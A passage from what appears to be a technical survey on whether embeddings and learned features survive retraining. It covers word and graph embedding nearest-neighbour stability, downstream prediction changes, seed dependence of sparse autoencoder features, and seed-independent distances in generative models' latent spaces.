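Many nearest neighbours do not survive retraining. In the tests described below, word2vec runs that differed only in seed usually agreed on fewer than 60% of nearest neighbours, and overlap in graph embeddings rarely came close to its maximum.

Scholars who study texts met this problem before most engineers did, because they read the neighbours themselves. An engineer usually feeds word embeddings into another program, such as a classifier of positive and negative reviews, and judges them by how well it performs. A historian or linguist trains an embedding on one body of text, looks up the words closest to a word of interest, and treats the list as evidence of what its writers associated with that word. Linguists had used this method to trace how "gay" came to be associated with homosexuality during the twentieth century.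 Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, compare this use to a survey that asks the writers to free-associate. If the list changes with the seed, the finding changes too. Scholars often cannot add more text either, because the set of eighteenth-century books, for example, is fixed.

### Three runs on the same books

In *Bad Company*, Hellrich and Hahn (2016) trained word2vec three times for each setting, with 200 dimensions. They used English fiction and German books from Google's scanned collection, for the years 1900–1904 and 2005–2009. The table gives the share of words that had the same nearest neighbour in all three runs after one, five and ten epochs.

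| Text | Five-word sequences | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English fiction, 1900–1904 | 143 million | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| English fiction, 2005–2009 | 4,658 million | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| German, 1900–1904 | 135 million | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| German, 2005–2009 | 546 million | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

For the older English fiction, at least one of the three runs gave a different closest word in 60% of cases, even after ten epochs. Comparing up to 50 neighbours instead of one gave similar figures. The usual quality check, which compares the embedding's similarities with human ratings of word pairs, gave almost the same score for all three runs, so it would not have revealed these differences.

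Some of the disagreements are harmless. For "guess", two runs gave "reckon" and one gave "suppose". But for "romantic", a word more frequent than about 94% of the vocabulary, the three runs gave "lazzaroni" (a historical name for the poor of Naples), "fanciful" and "melancholies". Hellrich and Hahn picked these examples from the cases of disagreement, so they do not show how often runs disagree. Training time helps to explain why scholars seldom repeated their runs. On Hellrich and Hahn's server, one epoch on the largest collection took five days, so a run of ten epochs took 50.

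*Don't Get Fooled by Word Embeddings* (2017), a paper for scholars in the humanities, compares the neighbours of the 1,000 most frequent nouns across models trained on 645 German texts from the nineteenth century, three with each of three methods. In two of the three word2vec models, the closest neighbours of "Herz" (heart) were words with negative associations, such as "schmerzen" (pain). In the third, they were more positive, such as "herzen" (to caress).

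One method agreed with itself perfectly. SVD-PPMI counts how often each word w occurs near each context word c and computes

PPMI(w, c) = max( log( P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ), 0 ),

which is positive when the two words occur together more often than chance would predict. It then compresses the table of these values with a standard matrix factorization. There are no random starting weights, and the order of the text doesn't matter. Hellrich and Hahn recommended the method and switched their own project to it. They rejected the simpler remedy of fixing word2vec's seed, which they said gives only "faux reliability", much as Gensim's developers do.

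In the 2016 experiments, SVD-PPMI matched human ratings much less closely than word2vec did, with a correlation of 0.35 against about 0.5 on the older English fiction, although the settings were chosen for word2vec. Perfect agreement between seeds also doesn't show whether the neighbours depend on which texts were in the collection.

### When the documents change

Antoniak and Mimno treated the collection itself as a sample. A court's published opinions, for example, are only some of the opinions that its judges might have written. They used six small collections (opinions of two US appeals courts, sports and music articles from *The New York Times*, and posts from two Reddit forums) and four embedding methods. For each combination they trained 50 models in each of three settings:

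- Fixed: every document once, always in the same order, so that only the method's own randomness varies.
- Shuffled: every document once, in a new random order each time.
- Bootstrap: as many documents as in the original collection, drawn at random with replacement. Some documents appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all.

Resampling the documents made the similarities between words more variable for all four methods, and it could change neighbour lists drastically. In seven bootstrap runs of word2vec on Ninth Circuit opinions, no word appeared in all seven lists of the ten words closest to "pregnancy". One list included "viability", "abortion" and "fetus". Another included "incarceration", "visit" and "birthday", and a third included "stepfather", "grandmother" and "jaw". The first and third lists have no word in common. A legal scholar studying how these judges discuss pregnancy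 could have reached quite different conclusions from different runs.

The nearest neighbours of "evolution" were steadier when GloVe, a method that learns from a table of word co-occurrences, was trained on posts from a science forum. All seven runs ranked "selection" first, but one run had "human" and "humans" near the top and another had neither in its top ten.

Variation was larger in small collections, and resampling whole documents instead of sentences also increased it. A defendant's name may appear dozens of times in one court opinion and nowhere else in the collection. If the resampling leaves out that opinion, the name and all its co-occurrences disappear.

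PPMI was the most variable of the four methods in Antoniak and Mimno's experiments, even in the fixed setting, which seems to contradict Hellrich and Hahn's results. Antoniak and Mimno had removed a fixed random seed from the software, which, like word2vec, skips some very common words at random. This skipping probably caused the variation. A method without random starting weights can therefore still vary between runs if words are randomly removed from the text first.

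Hellrich and Hahn warned against training on samples of a collection because the results agreed so poorly. Antoniak and Mimno instead treated that poor agreement as information about how far to trust the neighbours, and they recommended averaging similarities over many bootstrap runs.

### Which words lose their neighbours

A word's frequency only weakly predicts whether its nearest neighbours survive retraining. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea, 2018) defines a word's stability as the share of its ten nearest neighbours that two embeddings have in common. Across ten runs of word2vec on a small collection of English text, rare words were unstable and very frequent words were stable, but words of medium frequency ranged widely in stability.

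To find out why, they fitted a regression that predicts stability from properties of the word, the text and the method. It covered 2,521 words, seven text collections, three methods and five embedding sizes, and explained about 30% of the variation in stability. Frequency alone explained less than 1%, and leaving it out of the full model made no difference.

This result is weaker evidence about seeds than it appears. The regression used 27,794,025 comparisons, which is exactly 2,521 words times every ordered pair of the 105 combinations of collection, method and dimension, so only about one comparison in 105 was between embeddings made in the same way. The differences in text, method or dimension among the rest could easily hide any effect that frequency has when only the seed changes.

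Part of speech mattered more. Numerals kept 47% of their neighbours on average, nouns and verbs about 30%, prepositions 25% and punctuation marks 22%. This may be because a number such as "seven" has obvious close relatives, while a preposition can occur next to almost anything. Words that first appeared late in the training text were also less stable. Wendlandt and colleagues attribute this to the order in which word2vec reads the text, but rare words also tend to appear late, so part of the effect may be due to frequency.

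Ambiguity had less effect than one might expect. In Hellrich and Hahn's English data, words with more dictionary senses kept their nearest neighbour more often. The pattern was weaker among frequent words, so it probably arose because rare words have few listed senses.

Borah, Barman and Awekar (2021), in *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?*, divided the vocabulary into five equal groups by frequency. Average stability rose with frequency but varied widely within every group, including the most frequent fifth, so a scholar can't pick out the trustworthy words from a frequency list and has to compare runs. The study also compared word2vec, GloVe and fastText, a relative of word2vec, over five seeds on four collections of 41 to 49 million words. FastText was the most stable method for 63% of words, GloVe for 24% and word2vec for 13%.

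### More text, more dimensions and more training

Each of these helps in some cases, but none makes the neighbours fully stable.

In Hellrich and Hahn's English fiction, about 33 times as much text raised agreement after ten epochs from 0.40 to 0.57. In German, four times as much text made no difference (0.54 and 0.53). A larger collection also has a larger vocabulary, which adds rare words and more candidates for every neighbour list.

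In tests by Borah and colleagues, all three methods became more stable with more dimensions, but the gains levelled off at around 300. Neighbours also changed when two embeddings had different dimensions, so two researchers who train with 100 and 400 dimensions may get different neighbours for that reason alone.

The effect of longer training depended on the method:

- Word2vec became much more stable with more epochs.
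- GloVe became more stable up to about five epochs, and then less so.
- FastText hardly changed. Its runs shared about 90% of their neighbours, while word2vec and GloVe were still below 60% after 30 epochs.

FastText is probably stable partly because it builds a word's vector from vectors for short sequences of letters, so words that share a stem tend to be neighbours in every run. These neighbours are reliable but may be of little use to a historian. A list containing "romantic", "romantically" and "unromantic" would reappear after every retraining without showing what the writers of the corpus thought of romance.

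Longer training also doesn't make separate word2vec runs match completely. In Hellrich and Hahn's models, vectors changed very little after four to six epochs, yet three such models still gave different nearest neighbours for roughly half the words. Like the image classifiers in the previous section, separate runs settle into different arrangements.

### What changes downstream

Unstable neighbours don't necessarily harm a program that uses the embeddings. Wendlandt and colleagues trained a network to label each word with its part of speech, starting from word2vec vectors. Accuracy was 95.5% when training could adjust the vectors and 85.0% when they were frozen. When the vectors could change, training moved those of unstable words furthest. This further training seems to compensate for some of the instability, though unfreezing the vectors also gives the network more trainable parameters.

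Measurements taken directly from the distances have no such correction. Borah and colleagues applied a standard bias test to three runs of each method. The test checks, for example, whether words for mathematics are closer to male names than words for the arts are, and a score of 0 means no difference. On that question, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.49 for word2vec and from 0.84 to 0.86 for fastText. In a comparison of young and old people's names, word2vec's scores ranged from −0.04 to 0.06, so even the direction of the bias changed. The choice of method could matter more than the seed. On a question about mental and physical illness, fastText scored about −0.9 and GloVe about 1.4.

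Companies face a related problem when they retrain embeddings on fresh data. In *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020) trained embeddings on two copies of Wikipedia collected about a year apart, each with about 4.5 billion words. They then trained the same simple classifier on each embedding and counted the test items whose predictions differed. Both embeddings in a pair used the same seed, but the training programs ran on many threads, which adds some randomness. In one sentiment task, training the embedding on 1% more data changed 15% of the predictions.

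Embeddings that take up more memory changed fewer predictions. Memory here means the bits stored per word, which is the dimension times the number of bits per coordinate. Leszczynski and colleagues varied the dimension from 25 to 800 and the precision from 1 to 32 bits, and fitted the rule

percentage of changed predictions ≈ C − 1.3 · log₂(bits per word),

where C depends on the task and the embedding method. Each doubling of memory thus reduces the share of changed predictions by about 1.3 percentage points. That cut about a third of the changes in the most stable case, from 3.5% to 2.2%, but only a twentieth in the least stable, from 25.9% to 24.6%. Going from 100 to 800 bits per word is three doublings, or about 3.9 points.

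The rule holds only below about 1,000 bits per word, after which the instability levels off. Uncompressed embeddings use 32 bits per coordinate and pass that limit at 32 dimensions, so the rule mainly applies to compressed embeddings. Doubling the precision reduced instability slightly more than doubling the dimension (1.4 points against 1.2), but precision above 4 bits made little difference. Dimension mattered more than precision for accuracy.

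For ordinary linear regression, the disagreement can be calculated exactly. Write an embedding with one row per item as X = USVᵀ (its singular value decomposition), and let y be the list of values to predict. The fitted predictions are UUᵀy. A second embedding with matrix Ũ gives ŨŨᵀy, and the expected squared difference, divided by the expected squared size of y, is

tr( (UUᵀ − ŨŨᵀ)² Σ ) / tr(Σ),

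where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and Σ describes how the values in y vary together. An invertible linear map of X leaves UUᵀ unchanged. The original and flattened rectangles of animals would therefore have a disagreement of exactly zero, although every animal has a new nearest neighbour.

In practice, though, neighbour overlap correlated strongly with the stability of predictions. Across settings with different dimensions and precisions, the rank correlations were 0.74 to 0.92 on three main tasks, compared with 0.68 to 0.84 for the measure derived from the formula. Part of this correlation probably arises because low memory harms both neighbours and predictions, so it may not hold between two seeds at one fixed setting.

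The pattern also appeared in embeddings of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. Doubling the memory reduced the instability of missing-link predictions by 7% to 19%. With small BERT models the trend was the same but noisier. Leszczynski and colleagues attribute the noise to BERT's own training being unstable.

### The same question for graphs

The largest current study of retraining, by Schumacher and colleagues, covers graph embeddings. They trained five methods on seven real networks (citations, friendships, web links, drug interactions and co-authorships) with between 2,405 and 51,820 nodes. They used eleven embedding dimensions, doubling from 4 to 4,096, and ran each setting 30 times, giving 435 pairs of runs per setting. Only about 11,500 of the more than 150,000 embeddings come from real networks. The rest come from artificial graphs, whose size and density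 the researchers could vary.

One of the methods, node2vec, closely resembles word2vec. It takes random walks through the graph and treats each walk as a sentence and each node as a word. The table shows the most common patterns, though some of the seven networks don't follow them.

| Method | How it learns | Neighbour overlap as dimension grows | Changed predictions as dimension grows |
|---|---|---|---|
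| node2vec | predicts nearby nodes on random walks | rises to a fairly high plateau | fewer |
| ASNE | treats a node's links and attributes as words | rises to a fairly high plateau | fewer |
| DGI | tells the real graph from one with scrambled attributes | usually rises, in some networks only slightly | fewer |
| GraphSAGE | combines the attributes of sampled neighbours | rises to a low peak, then falls | fewer, then slightly more |
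| VERSE | reproduces a chosen measure of similarity between nodes | low, with a peak at middle dimensions | fewer, then more |

The Jaccard similarity between a node's neighbour lists in two runs was rarely close to 1. Second-order cosine similarity, a less strict measure, was usually near 1 for every method except GraphSAGE. It is the cosine between two vectors, one per run, that hold the node's similarities to every node in either run's neighbour list.

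Suppose a node's two nearest neighbours are a and b in one run and c and d in the other:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Second run | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The two neighbour lists share no nodes, so their Jaccard similarity is 0, but their second-order cosine is 0.999. Four nodes were almost equally close, and small changes reordered them. Such near-ties would explain why neighbour lists change so easily while the underlying similarities barely change.

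However, second-order cosine can be high even when the neighbours change, because it compares lists of mostly positive numbers. If a word's similarity to a and b were 0.9 in the first run and 0.5 in the second, and its similarity to c and d the reverse, the score would still be 0.85. A high score therefore doesn't show that the neighbours can be trusted. Someone who reads the list of neighbours needs to know how much it overlaps between runs.

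### Stable accuracy, changing answers

For each embedding, Schumacher and colleagues trained a classifier to predict either a node's category or whether two nodes are linked. Accuracy varied very little between the 30 runs at a given dimension, but individual predictions differed. Earlier studies of graph neural networks and knowledge graphs had found the same pattern.

Part of the improvement at higher dimensions comes from accuracy itself. If two classifiers are wrong on shares q and q′ of the test items, the share on which they disagree must lie between |q − q′| and q + q′ (or 1, if the sum is larger). Two classifiers with 10% errors can disagree on at most 20% of items, and two with 30% errors on up to 60%. Schumacher and colleagues therefore also calculated where the actual disagreement lay between its minimum and maximum:

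(disagreement − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

With this correction, the clear trends across dimensions mostly disappeared. Fewer predictions changed at higher dimensions largely because the classifiers made fewer mistakes, not because they agreed more than their accuracy required.

The predicted probabilities were usually very similar between runs, even where the labels differed. A node with a 51% probability of belonging to a category in one run and 49% in another gets a different label, though the probabilities differ by two points. Labels are most likely to change for nodes near such a boundary.

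### Choosing a dimension

The most stable embedding dimension is often not the most accurate one. Schumacher and colleagues resampled the 30 runs 10,000 times for each combination of network, method and stability measure, checking each time whether accuracy at the most stable dimension was within one percentage point of the best. It nearly always was for some combinations and almost never was for others, and none of the five methods gave a consistent result across all networks and measures. The most stable dimension could be higher or lower than the most accurate one.

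With node2vec, ASNE and DGI, accuracy often levelled off over a wide range of dimensions while stability kept improving. Choosing a larger dimension within that range could give more stable neighbours without reducing accuracy, though training would take longer. With GraphSAGE and VERSE, very high dimensions often reduced both accuracy and stability.

Larger graphs generally needed more dimensions before node2vec, ASNE and VERSE became stable, and smaller graphs were often more stable at most dimensions. Density had no consistent effect. The researchers chose most training settings at 128 dimensions and reused them at all the others, so some of the instability at the lowest and highest dimensions may come from unsuitable settings. When they chose settings separately for each dimension on one network, the general trends stayed about the same.

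## Do the features that sparse autoencoders find survive a change of seed?

Some features survive a change of seed. Researchers have found counterparts for more than 90% of the features in a very small dictionary, but for only about 30% in a very large one. In these comparisons, every autoencoder is trained on the same finished language model and only the autoencoder's seed changes, so the results don't reflect differences between separately trained language models.

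### What a sparse autoencoder does

An activation is the vector that a layer of a network puts out for one input, such as a word in a sentence. Single units of a layer are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers suspect that a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that searches for such directions. It takes an activation h of d numbers and computes

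z = σ(Wh + b) and then ĥ = Dz + c.

The list z has F entries, usually many more than d, and nearly all are zero for any given input. The columns of the table D, the dictionary, are directions called features. The output ĥ is therefore a sum of a few features, each multiplied by its entry in z, plus a constant vector c. Training brings ĥ as close as possible to h.

SAEs differ in how they keep z sparse. A ReLU SAE sets negative entries to zero and adds the sum of z's entries to the loss as a penalty. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is active and label it accordingly, for example as "legal citations".

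The loss depends on ĥ and on the sparsity of z, so two dictionaries with different directions can reach the same loss. Most of the studies below change only the SAE's initial weights and keep the training data in the same order, which probably makes the runs easier to match.

### What counts as the same feature

Like the units of separate runs, features have no common order, so researchers compute the cosine between every feature of one dictionary and every feature of the other. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the largest total cosine, and a pair counts as a match if its cosine is at least 0.7. A simpler rule pairs each feature with its highest-cosine counterpart, even if two features share one. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the two rules produced nearly identical sets of matched features, with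 an overlap of 0.978.

A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, since the best of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically reach a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given feature. But 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two "matching" features may share only half of their squared length. The threshold is workable because matched pairs fall into two groups, one with high cosines and one with low. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a stricter threshold lowered the share of reproducible features for every type of SAE without changing how the types ranked.

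Additional conditions can matter more than the threshold. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, also compare the rows of W, which detect features. They count a feature as shared only if the rows of W give the same pairing as the columns of D, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tested SAEs trained on handwritten digits with and without the extra condition. About 48% of features had a counterpart when they compared only the columns of D, but 1.7% did when they also compared the rows of W. Percentages from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

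### Larger dictionaries agree less

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, and found that 42% of the features matched. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% matched.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the features in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict fairly well where the feature was active. The feature paired with it in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10.

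A very small dictionary can reproduce much better. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used SAEs to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning into types, such as checking a result. With a 15-feature dictionary, 93.3% of features matched on average across five seeds.

| Activations from | Features in the dictionary | Share matched | Approximate number matched |
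|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, one vector per sentence | 15 | 93.3% | 14 |

| Pythia 160M (stricter test) | 32,768 | 42% | 13,800 |
| Llama 3 8B (stricter test) | 131,000 | 30% | 39,000 |

A larger dictionary seems to add reproducible features along with many more that aren't, so the number of matched features rises while their share falls. The Llama dictionary has four times as many features as the Pythia one and nearly three times as many matched features. This comparison is only a rough guide because the models differ too, but Paulo and Belrose found that the matched share also fell with dictionary size within Pythia.

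Stability across seeds also depends on k, the number of features active at once. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia 70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions. At k = 64, 64% of features reappeared in both other seeds, compared with 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. Only about a fifth of the features were still in regular use at k = 256, and even among those, only 16% were stable.

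Longer training helps up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of features that almost never reappeared fell early in training, then levelled off at about 8% and stayed there even after 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

### TopK against ReLU

Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with the same sparsity. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the reverse on artificial data with known true features. The average cosine between a learned feature and its true counterpart was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for ReLU.

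Their argument for TopK rests on a theorem about sparse sums. A dictionary D satisfies the spark condition if no two different lists z with at most k nonzero entries give the same output Dz. If two such dictionaries reproduce a suitable collection of examples exactly, with at most k active features per example, they have the same features up to order and scale. A TopK SAE with no reconstruction error would meet these requirements.

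Real SAEs don't reconstruct activations exactly, and nobody knows the true number of features or how many are active at once. The artificial test had 16 true features with three active at a time, and the SAE was set to match both numbers. The theorem also assumes a collection of k · C(F, k)² examples, where C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from F. That is 940,800 for the toy problem, and a number with 402 digits for 32,768 features with 64 active. Fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

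Song and colleagues also report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a real language model. This figure is an average cosine over all pairs, so it doesn't contradict the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found. Every pair could have a cosine of 0.8, or three quarters of the pairs could be identical and the rest have a cosine of 0.2.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the SAE types on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reproduces.

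| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Stable | Unstable | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

On real activations, ReLU SAEs learn dictionaries that depend less on the seed than those of TopK SAEs, but they reconstruct the activations less accurately.

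### Unstable features in a shared region

An unmatched feature could be noise, or it could be another way of describing something that both runs captured. Suppose a model represents the day of the week as a position on a circle, and an SAE has three features for the plane containing that circle. One run might put them at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can produce any point in the plane by adding at most two features. But every feature in one run is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the other, a cosine of 0.5, so the matching procedure finds no match between the runs here.

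Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much seed dependence is of this kind. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared. They then tested their explanation in four ways:

- They compared the directions that the unstable features of different runs span. The main directions from one run described the unstable features of another run almost as well as that run's own main directions did.
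- They trained a simple classifier to recognize unstable features by their direction. It worked about as well on a new seed as on the one it had learned from.
- They measured how evenly the features fill the 768 dimensions. The effective rank of the unstable ones was 59 to 65% of the full dimension, against 80 to 81% for the stable ones.
- They built artificial activations from 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features in nearly every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

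The first two tests are good evidence that unstable features occur in similar regions from run to run. The rank comparison is weaker, because a small set of vectors fills a space less evenly than a large one. If the roughly 1,600 unstable features and 8,600 stable ones were all random, the formula for effective dimensions given earlier for CKA would put the two sets at about 68% and 92%, a gap at least as large as the measured one. A region that takes up 60% of the space is also a loose constraint, since a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside it. The artificial test shows that a shared plane is enough to cause instability, but that plane covered two dimensions out of 32, much narrower than anything measured in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that every unstable feature arises this way.

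If many features share a region, a feature could pass the 0.7 test by landing near a direction there that isn't its true counterpart. To test for this, Lim and colleagues checked whether matched features are active on the same words. The median correlation between matched features was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so most matches are real.

Unstable features also matter less to the model. They are active less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%), so Gerasimov and colleagues compared switching off a number of stable features with switching off four times as many unstable ones. Removing the unstable features did much less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions, even though their greater number more than made up for their lower activity. The automatic labels also differed, with "substring" appearing in 39% of those for unstable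 features and 11% of those for stable ones, and "phrase" in 4% and 32%, respectively.

### What the remedies cost

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of an SAE's weights. Among the features still active after training on Pythia 70M, the share that passed the strict test across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty left about 90% of the features inactive, with 1,699 of 16,384 surviving in one setting. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from at most 330 to roughly 600. Adding a surviving feature to the model's activations changed its text in the expected direction 13.0% of the time, up from 6.3%, but 115 of the 300 features sampled had no usable label and were excluded. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not test an ordinary SAE with about 1,700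 features.

Their unpenalized SAEs were also unusually unstable. Fewer than 10% of features had a close counterpart, while Lim and colleagues found 64% on the same layer of the same model. Lim and colleagues used a dictionary half as large, and training length may explain much of the remaining gap, since their SAEs were also unstable early in training. A remedy can look better than it is if the SAEs it is compared with are poorly trained.

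Another approach gives the features a fixed order. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs to reconstruct an activation from only the first ℓ features, for many values of ℓ, which forces the most useful features to come first. On artificial data, the average cosine with the true features rose from 0.48 for an ordinary SAE to 0.81. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, the early features agreed better across seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs, which use a few nested groups of features instead of a strict order. The late features and the dictionary as a whole agreed worse. One likely reason is that a late feature is trained only when ℓ is large enough to include it. The method also takes more computing time, and reconstruction on Gemma was slightly worse.

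The remaining remedies combine several runs. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) used bagging, which averages the outputs of eight SAEs with different initial weights. This is the same as joining the eight dictionaries into one and dividing every feature's activation by eight. They also used boosting, in which each SAE learns to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed. On Gemma 2 2B, a feature's highest cosine similarity to the features of other ensembles averaged 0.63 for bagging and 0.58 for boosting. The average was 0.27 for a single SAE with as many features as the whole ensemble.

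Part of the gain from bagging comes from combining more runs. If a feature had a 30% chance of appearing in any one run, it would have a 94% chance (1 − 0.7⁸) of appearing in at least one of eight independent runs. Individual features are no more stable, but the joint dictionary covers more of the possible features. It also contains near-duplicates, which make it harder to remove a concept by switching off its features. In a test of removing gender information from a classifier of professions, bagging scored lowest at 0.021, compared with 0.047 for the large single SAE and 0.066 for boosting. Bagging and boosting both require training eight SAEs, and boosting has to train them one after another.

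Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. It did slightly better on two standard tests of SAE quality and slightly worse on two others. The method needed only a modest number of source runs. The selection favours common features, so it would tend to drop rare but meaningful ones like the Supreme Court feature. Some of the chosen features became less reproducible during the further training, which suggests that unstable directions help reconstruction.

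An option that takes less compute is to predict which features are stable from a single run. Lim and colleagues did this by combining six statistics. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their prediction ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The best single statistic was how close a feature lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Features closer to their neighbours reappeared more often, although the researchers had expected isolated features to be more stable.

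### A useful description or the real parts

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a list of the features that the model uses. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, offer a geometric reason. Many concepts, such as days, colours and temperatures, lie on curves or surfaces, and an SAE can cover a curve with features in many equally good ways, as in the weekday example. On this view, individual features depend on the seed, and researchers should look for groups of features that together describe a curve.

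Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that activations are made of real parts. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of fixed "atomic" features, and prove that under certain conditions a dictionary too small to hold them all still recovers the most common ones. Larger dictionaries should then keep the common features and add rarer ones. They tested two models that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had counterparts in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

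The rising number of matched features fits this theory, as does the finding that they account for most of the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found few stable features, although many features still received plausible labels. Stability therefore reflects something the model learned, which a plausible label doesn't establish.

But a stable feature can be a mixture of several atomic ones. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, Peng and colleagues found one that responded to the word "transform", to electrical transformers and to the Transformers toy franchise. In their largest dictionary, separate features covered these meanings. According to the theory, such mixtures are efficient when an SAE has too few features or too strict a sparsity limit, so runs from different seeds could well learn the same mixture. The theory predicts that mixtures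 break up as dictionaries grow, and that rare features become reproducible once a dictionary is large enough. The 70% of features that were unmatched in the Llama dictionary neither confirm this nor rule it out, because nobody knows how many atomic features there are.

Current practical advice is closer to Paulo and Belrose's position. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error, and presenting an SAE's features as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

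## Is there a distance that retraining leaves unchanged?

In theory, retraining leaves one distance unchanged for some models. If two runs of a generative model learn exactly the same distribution, the shortest path between two items has the same length in both runs when measured through the model's outputs. Straight-line distances in the embedding may still differ.

### Models with a decoder

A generative model learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data. Many such models first draw a list of random numbers z, the latent vector, from a simple distribution such as a bell curve. A neural network f, the decoder, then turns z into an example f(z), such as an image, usually with some noise added. The latent space is the set of all possible z. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also has an encoder, a second network that estimates which z could have produced a given example. This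 estimate is the example's embedding.

Biologists train such models on proteins or on gene activity in single cells and read the latent space as a map. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) compare two models trained separately on the same gene data. The models produced similar clusters of cells, but the distances between the clusters differed considerably.

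The softmax models discussed earlier are free to change their embeddings by an invertible linear map. A decoder allows much more freedom, because it can undo any smooth deformation of the latent space. Let A be a smooth map that moves every latent vector to a new place and has a smooth inverse A⁻¹. A second model can use the vectors w = A(z) and the decoder

f_b(w) = f_a(A⁻¹(w)).

The second decoder maps w back to z and then applies the first decoder, so both models produce the same data with the same probabilities.

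For example, suppose a model has a single latent number z between 0 and 1, and its decoder maps z to a point on a half circle, f_a(z) = (cos πz, sin πz). A second run learns the same half circle but labels each point with w = (z + z²)/2 instead of z.

| | Item P | Item Q | Item R | Distance P to Q | Distance Q to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run (z) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Second run (w) | 0.12 | 0.375 | 0.72 | 0.255 | 0.345 |

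In the first run Q is exactly halfway between P and R, but in the second it is closer to P, and we can't tell from the data which run is right.

Most VAEs require the latent vectors to follow one fixed bell curve, but in two or more dimensions this doesn't determine the distances either. In a latent plane, each ring of points around the origin can be rotated by its own angle without changing the distribution, because the bell curve is the same in every direction. If two points lie in the same direction at radius 1 and radius 2, and only the outer ring makes half a turn, the distance between them grows from 1 to 3. Only restricted models avoid this problem. If the decoder is linear and the latent distribution is a bell curve, for example, the only change still possible is a rotation, which preserves distances. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) likewise warns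 that people usually measure straight-line (Euclidean) distance in a generator's latent space, although its distances and directions don't match the relations in the data.

### Measuring along the decoder's surface

The outputs of a decoder form a curve or surface inside the space of all possible data, in the way that the half circle lies inside the plane. Two runs that have learned the same distribution share this surface even if their latent spaces differ, so one can measure distances on it:

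1. Draw a path γ through the latent space from one item to the other.
2. Decode many points along the path, which gives a series of gradually changing outputs.
3. Add up the distances between successive outputs, Σ ‖f(γ(tᵢ)) − f(γ(tᵢ₋₁))‖.
4. Repeat this for other paths and keep the smallest total.

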